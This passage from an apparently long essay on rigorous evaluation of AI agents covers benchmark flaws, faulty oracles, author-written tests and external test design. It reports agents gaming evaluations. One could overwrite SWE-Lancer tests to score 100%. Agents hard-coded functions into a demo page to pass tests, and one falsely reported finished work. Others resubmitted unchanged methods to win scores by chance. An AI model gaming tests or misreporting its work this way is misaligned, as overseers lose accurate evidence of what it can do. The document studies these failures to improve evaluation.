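Here A is another model's score with the skill, U is that model's score without it, and the maximum is over the other models. A gain for any of them suggests that the skill contains something useful for the task.

The rule admitted 844 of 1,165 tasks (72.4%). Among tasks where the model under test scored at least 0.8 without the skill, the rule admitted only 52.6%. Nearly half of the high scores therefore came from tasks on which no other model benefited from the skill. Those scores are poor evidence that the model has absorbed what the skill teaches.

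The rule takes the best result among three other models, each with only two or three runs per version, so some tasks will pass by luck. The model under test also graded every run, including its own. Still, evaluators of the memory module could use the same idea by keeping only tasks on which the saved notes help some other agent. They should not select tasks by the candidate's own gains, because that would bias the result toward showing a gain. Since selection raises f, they should also report the gain on a representative set of tasks.

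### An agent that does nothing

The simplest baseline is an agent that takes no action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested one on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. It returned empty responses and passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The tasks it passed are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer asks for a ticket change that the policy forbids, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The benchmark counts the task as solved if the database stays unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes without having read the policy.

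Running both versions on the same flawed tasks doesn't remove the problem. A new part that makes the agent less likely to act would raise its score on these tasks, and the gain would look like better judgement. The airline checks block changes to the database, so part of their effect could come from this. Blocking a forbidden cancellation is the right result, but it doesn't show that the agent can help a customer. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set of tasks and don't report what share of them an idle agent would pass, which may differ from 38%. If the share were similar, an idle agent would outscore their agent without checks and come close to the agent with them.

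The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues developed from 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier work on their flaws, separates two requirements:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability in question. The idle agent shows that some airline tasks fail this requirement.
- **Outcome validity:** the oracle reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

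"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applied its checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by overwriting the tests with one that always passes. Flaws can also make scores too low. In the web browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points.

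### Unequal compute and unequal help

A candidate may outperform the baseline only because it uses more computation. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. If a new part gives it a second attempt, and a reliable test selects the better result, its success rate rises to 51% (1 − 0.7²). A fair comparison would give the baseline two attempts as well. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which cybersecurity agents kept improving as their token use grew by orders of magnitude. It also notes that when a time limit cuts runs short, a small gain in efficiency can make a large difference to success.

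Even under equal limits, one version may use its whole allowance while the other stops early, so evaluators should report how much each version used. If the memory module doubles the length of the prompt, they could also test a baseline that uses the same number of tokens for something else, such as a longer search of the repository.

The software around a model can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8. The surrounding software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing to decide. The scoring was also faulty, because it graded the format of the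 records and the agent's own account of its work, and gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues let the models make the decisions and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models then scored from 0.000 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. Both changes were necessary. With the original surrounding software, the seven models in a follow-up experiment tied under either scoring method. On τ-bench, whose scoring does check the outcome, switching among its four built-in versions of the surrounding software changed one model's score by up to 0.267. That is twice the gain from the airline checks, so a team that changes the surrounding software while adding a new part cannot tell which change helped.

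### Shortcuts and faulty oracles

A benchmark may also let an agent score well without doing the task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this problem into three steps: the benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the score then overstates the agent's ability. The paper measures the overstatement as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

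An audit of AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, found shortcuts in 24 of 36 tasks. In 11 of these, the weakness was in how the benchmark ran or scored the work. In another eight, the agent could read information it should not have had, such as the correct labels for a game-playing task. Four had publicly known answers, and one used data with a predictable structure.

The abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, but the detailed audit supports only the claim about exposures. It shows that 24 tasks had shortcuts, and several agents did not use them. In one task, the benchmark timed a sorting program on the same data five times, so a program could have stored the answer after the first trial. The agent wrote a real sorting program anyway, so its score is not misleading. In another task, the agent was supposed to search for an efficient sorting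 network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any input). It received full marks for reproducing a published one, so its score is misleading.

A shortcut that the agent does not yet use can still bias a paired comparison, because the new part may help the agent find it. For example, a memory module could save the stored answer from one sorting trial and reuse it in the next. The success rate would rise, and the developers would wrongly conclude that the agent had become a better programmer.

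An oracle that accepts wrong answers causes a different distortion. If it accepts a share e of failed runs, a true success rate of p appears as

p + (1 − p)e

When the error e is the same for both versions, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (1 − e), so real improvements look smaller than they are. If e differs between the versions, the comparison can also show a gain that does not exist.

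Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a scoring error in an evaluation built on τ-bench. The benchmark's scoring function resets the database and carries out the reference solution to determine the correct result, but it doesn't then restore the database to the state the agent left it in. Chen's software scored each run a second time after it had ended, so the second scoring compared the reference solution with itself. Replaying the recorded actions of 4,320 runs on a clean database lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points depending on the agent, and a different agent ranked first.

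If the faulty evaluation rejected no correct runs, the figures imply that it accepted about 83% of failed ones. At that rate, a real gain of 10 points would have appeared as less than 2. The benchmark's own software reads the score only once and is not affected, so the finding is no reason to doubt other published τ-bench results.

Chen recommends testing the oracle on runs whose correct verdict is already known. The oracle must fail a run that accomplishes nothing and a run in which the agent only says that it made the change. It must pass the reference solution and an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer. These controls take little effort, and evaluators can run them before running either version of the agent.

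### Reading the run logs

A run log records what the agent received, what it did at each step, and how the benchmark graded the result. Kirgis and colleagues used logs to look for faulty tasks in the original airline set of τ-bench. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse. They then gave two language models each task's instructions, log and reference answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the agent should have passed. Finally, they checked each task by hand.

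Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the 25 removed tasks. The search began with tasks that agents failed, so removing the faulty ones was bound to raise the scores. The result also depends on the manual check being right. Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another group had already found many of the same faults.

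Reading logs can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo broke it roughly four times as often under this pressure.

For the memory module, the most informative logs are from the tasks on which the two versions disagree, such as the 21 tasks in the example with twelve wins and nine losses. The evaluators can check whether the agent used a retrieved note in the twelve wins and whether a note misled it in the nine losses. If most of the wins happened without a note, the module's memory probably did not cause them. The logs also show how many tasks the module acted on, which gives the evaluators f.

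Evaluators with thousands of long logs need a language model to do much of the reading, and the model makes mistakes. Shao and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 53 logs from a science benchmark. The judge was right in 94% of the cases it flagged, but it found only 76% of the cases in which the agent had copied its answer from a source. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing such a judge against human labels on logs other than those used to write its instructions. They argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, so a model can be useful for reading logs of tasks that it can't do reliably itself. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes AI log-reading tools that helped the centre find and fix cheating in its own evaluations.

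Counting behaviours in logs does not establish their causes. If the agent succeeds more often when it retrieves a note, that may be because notes exist mainly for familiar, easy tasks. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment. To test the module's effect, the evaluators could repeat the note swap from the mechanism test with irrelevant notes of the same length and compare success rates.

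## Why tests written by the system's authors are weak evidence

Developers usually test their own system first, and sometimes nobody else tests it. A pass on their tests is evidence that the system works, but only if a system that didn't work would probably have failed.

Call a system good if it also works on cases that its developers did not write, and bad if it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives

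odds that it is good after a pass = odds before × P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, good and bad systems pass equally often, and the evaluators learn nothing from a pass.

Suppose the evaluators start at even odds, a 50% belief that the system is good. With invented but plausible pass rates, the two kinds of test compare like this:

| Test | Good systems pass | Bad systems pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
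|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' own | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 55% | 9% |
| External | 0.85 | 0.15 | 5.7 | 85% | 15% |

A good system is more likely to pass the authors' test than the external one, but a bad system usually passes the authors' test too. A pass therefore raises belief that the system is good by only five points.

Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. If ten of the authors' tests gave independent results, ten passes would raise belief to 88%. But if a bad system passes one test because the test contains the same mistake as the code, it will probably pass the other nine for the same reason, and belief should stay near 55%.

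Bad systems tend to pass their authors' tests because the tests share the system's assumptions, the authors chose cases that the design handles, they tuned the system on the tests, or the same AI wrote both the system and the tests.

### Assumptions that the code and the tests share

Suppose the memory module finds notes by matching their words to those in the bug report. Its developers believe this works, so they write a fixture that pairs a note about time zones with a query that mentions time zones. A user who reports that "the date is wrong after midnight" gets no note, and no fixture reveals the problem.

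Asking someone else to write the tests helps, but people who work separately still tend to fail on the same cases. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) gave one specification to 27 student programmers at two universities. Each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent errors would produce. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The experiment covered only one problem and studied programs, not tests, but anyone who writes down an expected result has to solve the same case as the programmer and can also get it wrong.

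This can happen without any contact between the two people, simply because some cases are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that an author gets a particular case wrong. If two authors work independently, the chance that both get a randomly chosen case wrong is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If a programmer and a tester work independently, each gets 5% of cases wrong, and all cases are equally hard, both are wrong on 0.25% of cases. If all the errors fall on the hardest tenth of cases, where each person is wrong half the time, both are wrong on 2.5%. The tester is then wrong on half of the cases the programmer got wrong. When the answer is yes or no, two wrong answers always agree, so the test passes despite the error.

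Language models from different companies can also share weaknesses. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested six models on whether a given version of a software package satisfies a stated requirement. In the package systems for JavaScript and Rust, the requirement ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later, so version 1.0.5 does not qualify. On 20 JavaScript questions about this rule, all six models scored 80%. On 27 Rust questions, they scored between 59% and 63%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 56%. The identical JavaScript scores do not prove that the models missed the same questions. Still, a team that has one model write a version check and another write its tests should not count on the tests to catch mistakes about this rule.

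### Cases that the design already handles

When developers write tests, they tend to think of the problems they built the system to solve. This is why SuperLocalMemory's reliability scenarios missed its ten hidden failures.

Huang, Ru and colleagues (2026) clearly illustrate what such tests can and can't support in *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns*. They built three small systems with safeguards against particular faults, such as a valid identifier that points to the wrong record, or an event that arrives twice. They tested each system on 12 families of scenarios, with ten variants of each. With the safeguards, every system finished correctly or safely refused in 11 of the 12 families, while the simple baselines did so in one or two.

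This is good evidence that the safeguards work against those faults, but Huang and colleagues warn that the results are not production success rates. The suite was built around those faults, so the safeguards act on a much larger share of tasks than they would in ordinary use. If such faults occur in one operation in a hundred, the safeguards can raise the overall success rate by at most one percentage point. To their credit, they also included a case in which the evidence the safeguards rely on is wrong, and all three systems failed it.

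AI models also seem to favour cases they can handle. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write texts in Bemba and Aymara, two languages in which models are relatively weak, as tests of translation into English. In one version the model wrote only the text, and in the other it also had to write the correct translation. The translations scored better on an independent metric in the second version, for all three models and both languages. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Bemba, the error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73, while for Claude Opus 4 it fell only from 4.07 to 3.89. Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation that a model avoids texts it can't translate well when it also has to supply the translation.

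### Tuning on the tests

Even tests that somebody else wrote lose much of their value if the system's builder can run them repeatedly. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two coding agents a working data table for web pages and asked them to rebuild it in a different programming framework. The agents had to deliver a library, meaning code that other programmers can reuse in their own pages. The researchers scored each result with 222 tests of the table's behaviour, which ran on a demonstration page because a table does nothing until a page uses it.

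The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each did the task three times under three conditions, for 18 runs in total:

- no access to the tests
- access, with an instruction to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal
- access, with a looser instruction

Agents with access could see the name of each test and whether it passed, but not its code.

Runs without access scored from 148 to 189. Eleven of the twelve runs with access scored 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests and scored 161.

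Ma and colleagues then audited the libraries separately, checking whether the demonstration page used the library to select rows, sort, resize and navigate the grid. In seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, the agent had written at least one of these four functions directly into the page, and the library's version was unused or missing. One run had no library, although the agent reported finishing the work.

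An ablation confirmed the audit. The researchers disabled all 12 library functions that the page did not use, and none of the scores changed. When they disabled the resizing code in a library that the page did use, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed.

The other four high-scoring runs used the library for all four functions, and each scored 222. The seven with an unused or missing part scored 221 or 222. A near-perfect score therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 for whether the agent had delivered a working library. The tests were accurate, since the demonstration pages did behave correctly, but the tests covered only part of the request. The study involved a single task, in which GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of its six runs with access and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in two of six. We don't know how common the problem is elsewhere.

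Tuning can also add new faults. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent repeatedly revised another using feedback from a benchmark. Some of the benchmark tasks used self-signed certificates, which software normally rejects because no outside authority has vouched for them. The first agent therefore gave the second a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions of the second agent kept the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless held-out tasks, even after further revision on a clean benchmark.

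A system can also fit a single case so closely that it works on nothing else. Some agents write small programs, called tools, to complete a task and then keep them for later tasks. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) collected 222 tools written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and tested each on 10 to 22 inputs the model had never seen. All but seven of the tools got every answer wrong. The tools ran without crashing on a little over half of the adversarial inputs but returned incorrect values. Hand-written tools passed every test in all 16 suites, so the tests were possible to pass.

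Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call this a verification-conformance gap, because the checks during the work verified the answer to each task but not whether the tool conformed to its full purpose. The agents that made these tools passed about a third of their tasks, and in the main experiment an agent that made no tools passed 34%, so the tools may have contributed little to the task scores. The 222 tools also come from three repetitions of the same eight sessions, so they represent far fewer than 222 independent failures.

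### When one AI writes the code and the tests

An agent that misreads a specification can put the misreading into both its code and its tests. In the six runs of the data table experiment where the agents had no access to the 222 tests, they checked their work with unit tests they had written themselves and still missed between 33 and 74 of the required behaviours. One agent considered testing its library in a browser but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic."

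*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how informative such tests are. Ten coding agents built 73 software features in a total of 263 stages. Each stage extended the agent's own earlier code, and the agents never learned whether previous stages had worked. The paper compared the last result of each agent's own tests with the results of hidden tests from the project's history.

Agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1, even lower than in the invented example.

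The share of passing self-tests that hid a failure was 28.7% when the previous stage had worked and 75.5% when it had failed. It might look as if the agents wrote much worse tests after a failure. But the agents were also much less likely to succeed at those stages, whatever their own tests showed:

| Previous stage | Stages that pass the hidden tests | The same, when the agent's own tests pass |
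|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The agents' tests were nearly uninformative in both situations. Most of the difference between 28.7% and 75.5% comes from the agents building on broken code. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, they never detected the earlier error.

The hidden tests could be at fault if they required something the agents could not have known. To check this, Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent started from working code or an untouched project, tested every stated requirement and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden ones. In 34 of these, a specification explicitly stated the first expectation the agent missed. In 12 it followed from the specifications, and in 14 from the project's existing code. One author made these judgements. Across all 239 such stages, the most common causes of failure were faulty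 logic and misread specifications, at 54.4%. An agent's own tests can easily miss such errors, because a test can address the right requirement and still contain the wrong expected result.

Other AI-written tests miss faults because they check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents in public projects. In 80.2% of them, the agent added no explicit check or only a weak one, such as confirming that a result exists without comparing it with the right value. A program can pass such a test by running without an error. The figure comes from searching the added lines for known patterns, so it does not measure how many faults the tests would catch. Some of the changed files may also have already contained stronger checks. Among newly created test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI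 Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, and agents may have improved since.

AI-written tests can also be too strict. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write test suites for short programming problems from only a description of each problem. They ran the suites on 2,464 programs that a more thorough set of tests had already sorted into correct and wrong. Suites from four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones.

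For the largest of these models, the likelihood ratio is about 12 (0.422 / 0.034) for a pass and about 0.6 for a failure. Starting from even odds, a pass raises belief to 93%, while a failure lowers it only to 37%. Authors' tests usually show the opposite pattern, in which a failure is informative and a pass is not.

The tests were too strict mostly because their expected answers were wrong. In a separate check of 164 suites from one model, 115 ran properly but rejected a correct solution because the model had miscalculated what the program should return. The models in the main experiment were older and answered without a reasoning step. Reasoning reduced the problem for the newer Claude Opus but did not help GPT-5.1.

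These results are compatible with those of *FEATUREARC*, because here the models tested programs they had not just written, and nobody adjusted the tests and the programs to fit each other. A coding agent that sees its own test fail can change either the code or the test until they agree. That would explain why a pass is much weaker evidence in *FEATUREARC*, although neither experiment tested this directly.

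### Whether models do better on their own questions

Since models now write many benchmark questions, a model might have an advantage on questions written by its own developer's models. The evidence on this is mixed.

A quarter of the 240 questions in SemVerBench come from official test suites, and Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed another quarter. None of the six models tested had a statistically significant advantage on its own family's questions. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, scoring 84.4% on questions from GPT and 74.4% on those from the other two families (p about 0.10). Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly worse on its own family's questions, scoring 70.0% on them and 83.9% on those from the other two.

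This is weak evidence that no advantage exists. Each family contributed only 60 questions, so the standard error of these differences is about 6 points, and the study would often fail to detect an advantage of less than 12 points. Five of the six models did score higher on their own family's questions. The comparison also doesn't separate any advantage from the difficulty of the questions, and Gemini may have proposed the hardest ones.

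Xu and colleagues did find a bias in their translation experiment. They compared each model's average rank on its own benchmark with its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks. When a model wrote the texts and a separate metric scored the translations, the model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places better on its own benchmark. When it also judged the translations, the advantage was 0.26 to 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first. The experiment used languages in which models translate poorly. In widely used languages, all three models score near the maximum, so any bias is hard to measure.

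The studies differ in how much control the models had. Chen and Liu discarded every answer the models proposed, had two independently written programs work out the right one, and kept a question only if both programs agreed. In the translation study, the models wrote whole texts in their own style, and in the more biased condition they also did the scoring. It therefore seems less risky to let a model propose test cases than to let it decide which answers are right. The memory module's developers could ask a model to invent bug reports, for example, as long as someone else decides which note the agent should find.

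### What the authors' tests are good for

In the invented example, failing the authors' test lowers belief to 9%, further than failing the external test does. A good system almost never fails a test that its developers built around it, so a failure is a serious warning. Developers can also easily run these tests after every change, and a failure often shows which part broke.

This reasoning only works if the expected results are right. Before anyone checked them, the Qwen test suites rejected between 58% and 81% of correct programs, so failing one was weak evidence that a program was wrong. The same was true in *FEATUREARC*, where 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests. Selection may partly explain this, because agents presumably fix the failures they take seriously and leave the rest. The agents dismissed 321 of the 367 final failures as unrelated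 to their work or older than it, but they had checked only 23 of those by running the same test on the original code.

Evaluators can make failures more informative by first running the tests on a program they know is correct. Chen and colleagues discarded every suite that rejected a known solution. False rejections by the Qwen suites fell to between 1% and 5%, although only 20% to 39% of the suites remained. For one model, they instead replaced the wrong expected values with the known solution's results. This raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still caught about 95% of the wrong programs. A known solution is not always available, since producing one may be the whole task. Checking tests against a correct program complements mutation testing, which shows whether the tests fail on faulty code.

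The authors' tests are also useful for catching regressions. A regression test only has to detect that something has stopped working, so it can be useful even if its authors misunderstood what users need. When someone else changes the system, the original authors' tests are external to that change. In *FEATUREARC*, the hidden tests of existing behaviour, taken from the projects' own histories, failed at the end of 11.1% of the agents' runs. The memory module's time-zone fixture is poor evidence that the module will help on an unfamiliar repository, but if a later rewrite of the lookup stops finding that note, the fixture will fail the first time anyone runs it.

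## Designing tests outside the development team

The memory module's developers could hide their test files from the agent, ask a colleague to write new cases, or pay another company to run the whole test. Each choice makes a different part of the test independent of them:

| Part of the test | It is independent when | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The repositories and bug reports come from projects the developers did not use | The module suits only the developers' own projects |
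| Author of the cases | Someone who has not seen the code decides what to test | The cases cover only the faults the developers had in mind |
| Oracle | The right answer comes from neither the system nor its developers | The test and the system share a mistake |
| Runner | Someone with no stake in the result runs the test and reports every run | The developers rerun the test until the score looks good |

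Medicine, defence and some AI companies use separate institutions as runners, but a small team can often borrow people from another group.

A test can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that decides whether an earlier analysis of an agent's action still applies after conditions have changed. Wang tried it on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark by other researchers, using scripts in place of an AI agent. The system allowed five legitimate transfers and refused 35 combinations of an attack plan and a policy. AgentDojo supplied the tasks and their success conditions, but Wang translated the plans into the system's terms and ran the test. The translation covered only 5 of the 16 user plans and 7 of the 9 attack plans, and the 35 combinations all reuse those seven attack plans. *Matoi* does not claim external validation, because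 its author ran the system.

### Hidden files and shared knowledge

Keeping the answers from a system is not enough to make a test held out, although developers sometimes use the term that way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, using their own tests as the example. Their system supervises AI agents that edit engineering designs and blocks changes that break a rule. In one experiment, they kept the tasks and the answer key for 48 cases in separate directories and used separate programs to read them. They call this "separation of files and read paths, not independence of case semantics".

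An author who had not coded the rules wrote another set of 40 cases, but the instructions included the names of the rules and the facts that trigger them. Someone with that list will mostly write cases for rules that exist and is unlikely to notice a missing one. In a further set, the same AI both worked out the expected results and reviewed them.

For a later set of 30 cases, the written material instead gave the engineering requirements, one of which was that a cooling plate must have twelve channels, each 1.6 mm wide. One case supplied a plate with twelve channels that were 2.4 mm wide, and the system accepted it because it counted the channels but had no rule about their width. An author working from the list of rules would have had little reason to try such a plate. Wang and colleagues don't call this set independent either, because they have not documented that the people who wrote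 the cases took no part in building the system.

The oracle can also share components with the system. The group wrote a separate program to measure the finished brackets, but it used the same geometry library as the program that made them. A fault in that library could affect both programs.

### From a frozen version to a recorded result

An external test of the memory module takes six steps:

1. **Freeze the system.** The developers hand over one version of the module, together with the model version, prompts, tools and starting notes. Any later change creates a new candidate.
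2. **Have outsiders write the cases from the specification.** They learn what the module should do and for whom. They don't see the code, the developers' fixtures or the list of known faults.
3. **Check each case on a reference solution and on a system that does nothing.** The reference should pass and the idle system should fail.
4. **Fix the scoring.** Before the first run, the evaluators write down the oracle, the number of runs per case, the treatment of crashes and timeouts, and a way to settle disputes about a case.
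5. **Run the test.** The runner keeps the cases away from the developers, saves the logs and reports every run.
6. **Record every disclosure.** Whenever the developers learn something about the results, the runner notes what they learned, when, and which version it concerned.

The third step finds many of the bad cases. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a tool that writes extra tests for coding benchmarks. The tool builds three copies of the repository: one with the agent's repair, one with a known correct repair, and one with no repair. It discards any test that passes on the unrepaired copy, because such a test cannot show that the agent fixed anything. It also discards any test that the correct repair fails.

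The correct repair is a poor basis for deciding what the tests should require, because it includes choices that the task left open, such as the wording of an error message. A test that requires the same wording would fail an agent for solving the problem differently. Yao and colleagues therefore have a second AI agent compare each test with the task description alone and reject any test that requires more than the description does.

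A system that does nothing will also pass fair cases in which the agent should refuse, like some of the airline tasks. The evaluators should pair each of these cases with a similar one in which the agent has to act.

### How feedback wears out a held-out test

Suppose the developers submit 20 versions of the module to a held-out test of 100 tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 50% on such tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 59% on average. The developers would choose the version with that score and report a nine-point gain that is due to chance. Versions of the same agent tend to succeed on the same tasks, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but the best score would still be too high.

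A test becomes partly a development test when its results influence the next version, even if the developers never see the tasks. They only need to learn the scores and keep the version with the best one. If they also learn which tasks failed, they can repair those cases without repairing the general fault. A pass or fail result reveals less than a score, and a score reveals less than a list of failures, but any of these can influence the next version. The record of disclosures helps a reader judge how much the results have influenced development.

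At first, the system's result matched the expected one in 28 of the 40 cases written with the list of rules. Wang and colleagues then revised the rules, the expected results and the checks on the same cases, and the matches rose to 40. The rise shows that they dealt with the problems they had found, but it isn't evidence about problems they hadn't found, and part of it came from correcting the tests. After such a revision, evaluators can keep the cases as regression tests, but they need new ones for the next external test.

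A test stays informative for longer if it is kept private, but a private test may also measure something different from the public one. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, studied this in a simulated market where six AI companies compete on 13 benchmarks. Language models planned for the companies, the regulator and the funders, while consumers followed fixed rules. For each benchmark, they compared the published score with the satisfaction of the users whose needs the benchmark matched most closely. When all the benchmarks changed from public to private, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten benchmarks and widened on the three for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

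In the simulation, a benchmark score is a weighted sum of a company's capabilities, and the private version uses slightly different weights. For fixed capabilities c, the score changes by

c · (w_private − w_public)

where w stands for the weights. Take an invented company with 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. A clinical benchmark that gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35 scores it at 0.605. If the private version weights the two equally, the score is 0.65. It has risen although the company's model is no better at clinical work. This is roughly what happened to the simulated clinical benchmark, because the companies had invested more in reasoning than in knowledge.

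A control condition supports this explanation. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and made only the reporting private, the consistent pattern disappeared. But they set the weights by hand, and starting with a different set of benchmarks changed which gaps widened. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and do not claim that any real benchmark behaves this way. For the memory module, the practical precaution is to check that the private cases have the same mix of bug types as the work the module is meant to do.

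### New scenarios, domains and formats

External cases can differ from the developers' own in several ways. New scenarios of a familiar kind, such as unseen bug reports from similar repositories, can reveal that the module has memorised particular cases. A new domain, such as embedded software instead of websites, tests assumptions about the projects. A new format changes how the task arrives. For example, a user might reveal the details of the bug over several messages instead of writing a full report. In adversarial search, the tester looks for failures and uses each response to choose the next attempt, so there is no fixed list of cases.

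A new domain is a weaker test if the developers first adapt the system to it. Wang and colleagues moved their supervision system from cooling plates to metal brackets, where it blocked all 25 hazardous cases. They had reused fifteen rules, added six for brackets, and devised the test cases themselves. The result shows that they could extend the system to brackets, but it doesn't show how the original rules would have handled the bracket cases.

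Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, combined several kinds of new test. In their system, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce an unwanted behaviour in a small language model. The study covered ten behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), hallucination and social bias. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, used it to train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator for scoring.

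For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents optimised the geometric mean of this share across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They knew the names of the benchmarks and their scores, but never saw the test questions.

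Chen and colleagues held out one further benchmark for each behaviour. The agents' instructions did not mention it, and the operating system blocked access to its data. They then added two more tests, so that each result had a different status:

| Test | What was new to the agents | How the researchers used the result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per behaviour | The questions | To guide each new proposal |
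| One held-out benchmark per behaviour | The whole benchmark | To choose among the leading methods |
| Petri, an open-ended audit | The format | For testing only |
| Larger models | The model under training | For testing only |

For all ten behaviours, the method that ranked first on the optimised benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. If the methods had made no real difference, the chance of getting ten out of ten would be about one in a thousand. The researchers had not used the held-out scores to pick these methods, so selection did not inflate this result. For the later tests, however, they chose the leading method with the best held-out score. This made the held-out benchmark a validation set, meaning data used to choose between candidates, so its score for the chosen method may be too high.

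Petri provided the test that had not been used to make any choice. It simulates adversarial situations to draw out bad behaviour, in conversations of one, three or five turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every behaviour and conversation length, which makes it less likely that the agents had only taught the models to answer benchmark questions. The gains on the held-out benchmark also persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although that benchmark had also been used to help choose the method.

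The variety of the development benchmarks also mattered, because improvements did not generalise when the agents optimised only one. Chen and colleagues say that an agent's best score on the benchmarks it optimised is biased upward because it is the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Some agents exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they detected this or other cheating, such as building training data to imitate a benchmark.

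In a separate week-long experiment on two larger models, the agents optimised the Petri scores directly and improved all ten behaviours together. Because they used Petri as a development test, it could no longer serve as an independent one in that experiment, though it still could in others.

The design keeps the AI agents quite separate from the tests, but it keeps the researchers less separate, because they built the system, selected the benchmarks and ran the audits. If another group ran the same methods on tests it chose itself, that would add evidence that these results cannot provide.

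### An independent corpus after a patch

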